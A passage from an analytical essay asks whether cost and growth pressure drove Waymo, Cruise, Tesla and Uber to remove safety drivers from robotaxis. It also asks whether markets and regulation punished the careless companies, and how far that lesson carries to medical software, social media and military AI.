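The break-even calculation treats a dollar saved by a company as equal to a dollar of harm to a pedestrian, although different people receive the savings and bear the harm. Pedestrians and cyclists, who get neither a ride from the robotaxi nor a share of the savings, made up 21% of the people killed on American roads in 2025, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026).

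Naked Capitalism's *Self Driving Cars Hit the Wall* (2023) also objects that people with no stake in the industry "never consented to their risks". But pedestrians never consented to the risks from human drivers either. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* describes how the American public got used to road deaths during the twentieth century and came to accept them in exchange for mobility. The objection is therefore strong against a car that is more dangerous than the drivers it replaces, or whose danger nobody knows, but weak against a safer one, because keeping that car off the road also exposes pedestrians to a risk they did not choose.

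A risk's familiarity matters to companies too, because the public judges new risks more harshly. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* contrasts the attention Waymo's stalled cars received during the San Francisco power cut with that day's road deaths nationwide, which average about 100 a day. The harsher judgment may be unfair to Waymo, but a company that ignores it can lose its permit.

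The risk of losing the permit can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. Safety drivers for Cruise's first five million driverless miles would have cost about $11 million, and GM had put more than $10 billion into the company. If GM valued Cruise at what it had spent, a 0.1% chance of losing the business was enough to cancel the saving from removing the drivers. This is a good argument for keeping the drivers until the evidence was better, though not for keeping them for ever, because Cruise could never have been worth $10 billion with a driver in every car.

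### Waymo could afford to wait

Waymo's history counts against the claim that cost decided when the driver was removed. The company tested for eight years before it began regularly running cars with no one in the driver's seat. It then took almost two years to start carrying riders from outside the company in those cars, though it had expected this to take only a few months.

Safety drivers cost Waymo about $13 million for the 6.1 million miles driven in 2019, a small expense for a company backed by Alphabet. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo now loses more than that every day. Waymo's patience shows that a rich company can wait, but we can't tell from it what Waymo would have done if it had been running out of money.

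Waymo's executives have openly acknowledged that their cars may kill someone. When an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, the co-chief executive, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi, she answered "I think that society will", according to ArnoldIT's *AI Will Kill, and People Will Grow Accustomed to That … Smile* (2025), which treats the answer as callous. She added that society should hold companies to a high standard and that companies should publish their crash data. Any company that drives millions of miles a week has to expect a fatal crash eventually, so admitting it is not evidence that Waymo accepted extra danger to save money.

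The pressure on Waymo may be greater now than it was in 2017. It reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and it needs new cities and freeways to keep them busy. It resumed freeway rides in July 2026 after a recall that turned out not to have fixed the problem. Growth plans could have influenced that decision, or Waymo could have honestly but wrongly believed that the new software worked. The company's public statements don't show which explanation is right.

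### Cruise and the pressure to grow

The best evidence of commercial pressure comes from Mathews's interviews with 11 former Cruise employees and contract workers. Several said Vogt became intensely focused on scale in 2023. One, who also described the goal of $150 million in annual revenue, said deployment decisions "were basically being made on the fly at night" by Vogt himself. Vogt declined to comment.

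That goal came too late to explain why Cruise first emptied the driver's seat in 2020, but it is relevant to the later decisions to add cars, hours and cities. Those decisions matter too, because a car that is safe enough for a few quiet streets at night may not be safe enough for a whole city all day.

Cruise was under some pressure earlier as well. Dan Ammann, its chief executive until the end of 2021, had clashed with GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, over when Cruise should sell shares to the public. Vogt replaced him, and within two months Cruise was opening its cars to riders. Employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. "These vehicles were not ready. And we would say as much," one told Mathews, pointing to the number of "unwanted public interactions" in the company's database. Another thought Cruise had started a little too early. A third said the cars were "thoroughly tested",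 with billions of simulated miles, trials on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers.

These accounts are anonymous, and Cruise had laid off many of its staff by then, so some may have had a grievance. But the employee who defended the testing said that in 2022 Cruise would shrink or stop its fleet over small problems. In October 2023, on the morning after one of its cars had dragged a woman along the street, Vogt and his chief operating officer kept the fleet running. Vogt's stated reason was the fleet's overall safety record. Stopping hundreds of cars costs much more than stopping a handful, so Cruise's standard for stopping the fleet seems to have slipped as the business grew.

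The technology blog Disconnect, citing a report by The Intercept, says Cruise aimed only to match an average Uber driver when driving near children, and that it was unclear whether its cars could do even that. Matching human drivers is a common target, and nobody has shown that Cruise once had a higher one, so the goal doesn't prove that Cruise lowered its standard. It would be more serious if Cruise ran driverless cars without knowing whether they met the goal.

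Safety drivers for the whole fleet would have cost only about 4% of what GM was spending on Cruise, so their wages alone do not explain the hurry. The main cost of waiting was paying thousands of engineers and other staff while Cruise had almost no revenue. The cost pressure on Cruise was therefore mainly pressure to show growth. On the day the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, Barra had just told analysts about the company's plans to expand.

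Vogt may also have believed that going faster would save lives. One former employee said Vogt talked about drunk driving and the yearly number of road deaths at almost every company meeting. A sincere belief like that can lead a company to lower its safety standard as readily as a revenue target can, because every month of delay seems to mean more deaths. It is also hard to separate from the financial motive, since both were reasons to go faster.

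Cruise's own investigation does not show whether cost decided when the driver was removed, because it did not examine how Cruise decided that its cars no longer needed one. Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise published, covers what the company told officials and explicitly excludes the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes. Exponent studied a single crash.

### Tesla's incentive to show an empty car

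Tesla has the most explicit financial incentive of the three. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion. According to the German broadcaster DW, one of the package's milestones is a million robotaxis that earn money without human drivers. Quartz's *Tesla paid $1 trillion for the future* reports that 75% of shareholders voted for it and that meeting all the goals would raise Musk's stake in the company from about 15% to 25%. In a filing defending the award, Tesla told shareholders that companies were "competing to be the first" to bring new AI to market.

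Safety drivers for a million robotaxis running 20 hours a day would cost about $237 billion a year, so the milestone would make little sense with safety drivers even if it didn't include the words "without human drivers".

The dates fit the incentive. Musk announced tests with nobody in the car a month after the vote, and public rides without a monitor began the following month. But Tesla was already working towards removing the monitor, and the award allows ten years, so a few weeks either way would hardly have affected Musk's pay.

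Tesla's monitors also cost too little to explain when it removed them. Monitoring a dozen cars cost less than $3 million a year. When Tesla took the monitors out, it sent staff to follow in other cars, which cost more, so saving wages cannot have been the immediate purpose. A more plausible purpose was to impress investors with robotaxis that ran without a monitor inside, because Tesla's share price depends on the belief that it can run millions of them.

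On the other hand, Tesla repeatedly missed dates that Musk had announced, even though Texas law would not have stopped it from removing the monitors sooner. A company that cared only about the announcement would have done so. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reported in July that the service had reached only a handful of cities beyond Austin in a year. The most likely reason for the delays and slow expansion is that the software was not ready.

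None of this shows whether the software was ready when Tesla removed the monitors. Tesla has not published the standard it used, and its crash record with monitors on board was not reassuring. It is therefore unclear whether Tesla lowered its standard, while there is moderate evidence that Cruise did.

### Uber's second operator

Uber never ran its cars without a safety driver, but it provides the most direct evidence that a company reduced human attention to get more out of its staff. It cut the crew of each test car from two to one so that it could run more cars, then put the second operator back after Elaine Herzberg's death. This suggests that it could have afforded the second operator all along.

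### How much can so few cases show?

Only a handful of companies have carried the public without a driver, and many others gave up first. *I lost my license*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, relays a tally from late 2023 in which six driverless-car companies had closed and three were struggling, after the industry had spent around $100 billion. The comparison leaves out companies that ran out of money before removing the driver. They might have been the most tempted to cut corners, or they might have failed because they refused to.

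The companies that remain differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of cost. Waymo started earliest, had the richest parent and published the most evidence. Its good safety record may have come from its caution, which its money made possible.

### Did the market punish the careless companies?

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main example of why competition doesn't have to lead to disaster. They accept that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list the early garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and aviation industries. They think these races happened because companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and ended when regulation made the companies pay.

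Narayanan and Kapoor then compare four robotaxi developers. Waymo was conservative and had the best safety results, while Cruise and Tesla were more aggressive and Uber's safety culture was "notoriously lax". Cruise closed and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the safer companies did better in the market because they were safer. They add that improving the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. They say regulation played a small but helpful part.

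This reading fits Waymo and Uber well. It explains Cruise less well, because concealment was a large part of why Cruise's cars stayed off the road. Cruise's dishonesty may have hurt it in the market more than the danger its cars posed.

It is also hard to call regulation's role small when Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. The DMV stopped Cruise while passengers were still using it.

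Tesla is the harder test of the theory. When the essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it remained to be seen how much Tesla's attitude to safety would hurt the company. Since then, a jury has ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash involving its driver-assistance system, but the company has also expanded its robotaxi service to several cities and won permission for up to 5,000 cars in Las Vegas. The theory will survive if Tesla's cars turn out to be about as safe as Waymo's, but it will be hard to defend if they turn out to be much less safe and Tesla prospers anyway.

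*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) summarises research on product safety, according to which companies invest in safety because unsafe products damage their reputation and lead to lawsuits and stricter rules. It adds that market forces may not produce enough safety, which is why liability law and regulation exist. Robotaxis pose an extra problem because they also endanger pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, cannot choose another company.

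IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* draws a gloomier lesson from the same industry, which is that companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly unless regulation and standards stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation to fill the gaps, so the two views are closer than they sound. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be right but doesn't show that the essay is wrong about cars.

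A better criticism is that the corrections came late. Uber changed its staffing after a death, and Cruise changed its software after a woman was dragged under a car. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that safety regulation "must be proactive, not reactive". Both cases fail this test, even though the companies eventually faced consequences. California's freeway ban on Waymo is more encouraging, because the DMV acted before any road worker was hurt. But it was the second intervention in six months over the same kind of mistake, and Waymo had been more careful than Uber or Cruise.

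### Which other decisions have the same safeguards?

The corrections relied on conditions that other industries may lack. A robotaxi crash happens in public, often on camera, and people can usually tell which company's car was involved. Companies have to report crashes to the government. In California, an agency can take one company's cars off the road within days.

Aviation has similar conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulators have been able to hold AI in aircraft to existing safety standards because they can penalise companies that fall short.

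Medicines have a stronger safeguard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that drug makers also compete to be first, but rarely race to the bottom on safety because they must prove their products safe through extensive testing before selling them, and face heavy liability and damage to their reputation if they cut corners. California's permits also require testing before commercial service, but no robotaxi company could have proved from test miles that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

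Mistakes by hospital software are harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Patients who die of sepsis were already ill, so people can detect the tool's failures only by comparing its warnings with medical records.

Harm is even harder to trace to a product on social media. Researchers still dispute how much harm feed algorithms have done, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market forces have arguably failed there and that regulators have been slow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues more broadly that most uses of AI need little or no approval, liability law is underdeveloped and customers struggle to judge safety. A company that removed human review under these conditions could save money immediately and might never face the equivalent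 of a suspended permit.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument because the systems are classified and their developers face different pressures. Their optimism about robotaxis therefore doesn't support removing human review from military decisions, where outsiders may never learn of a mistake.
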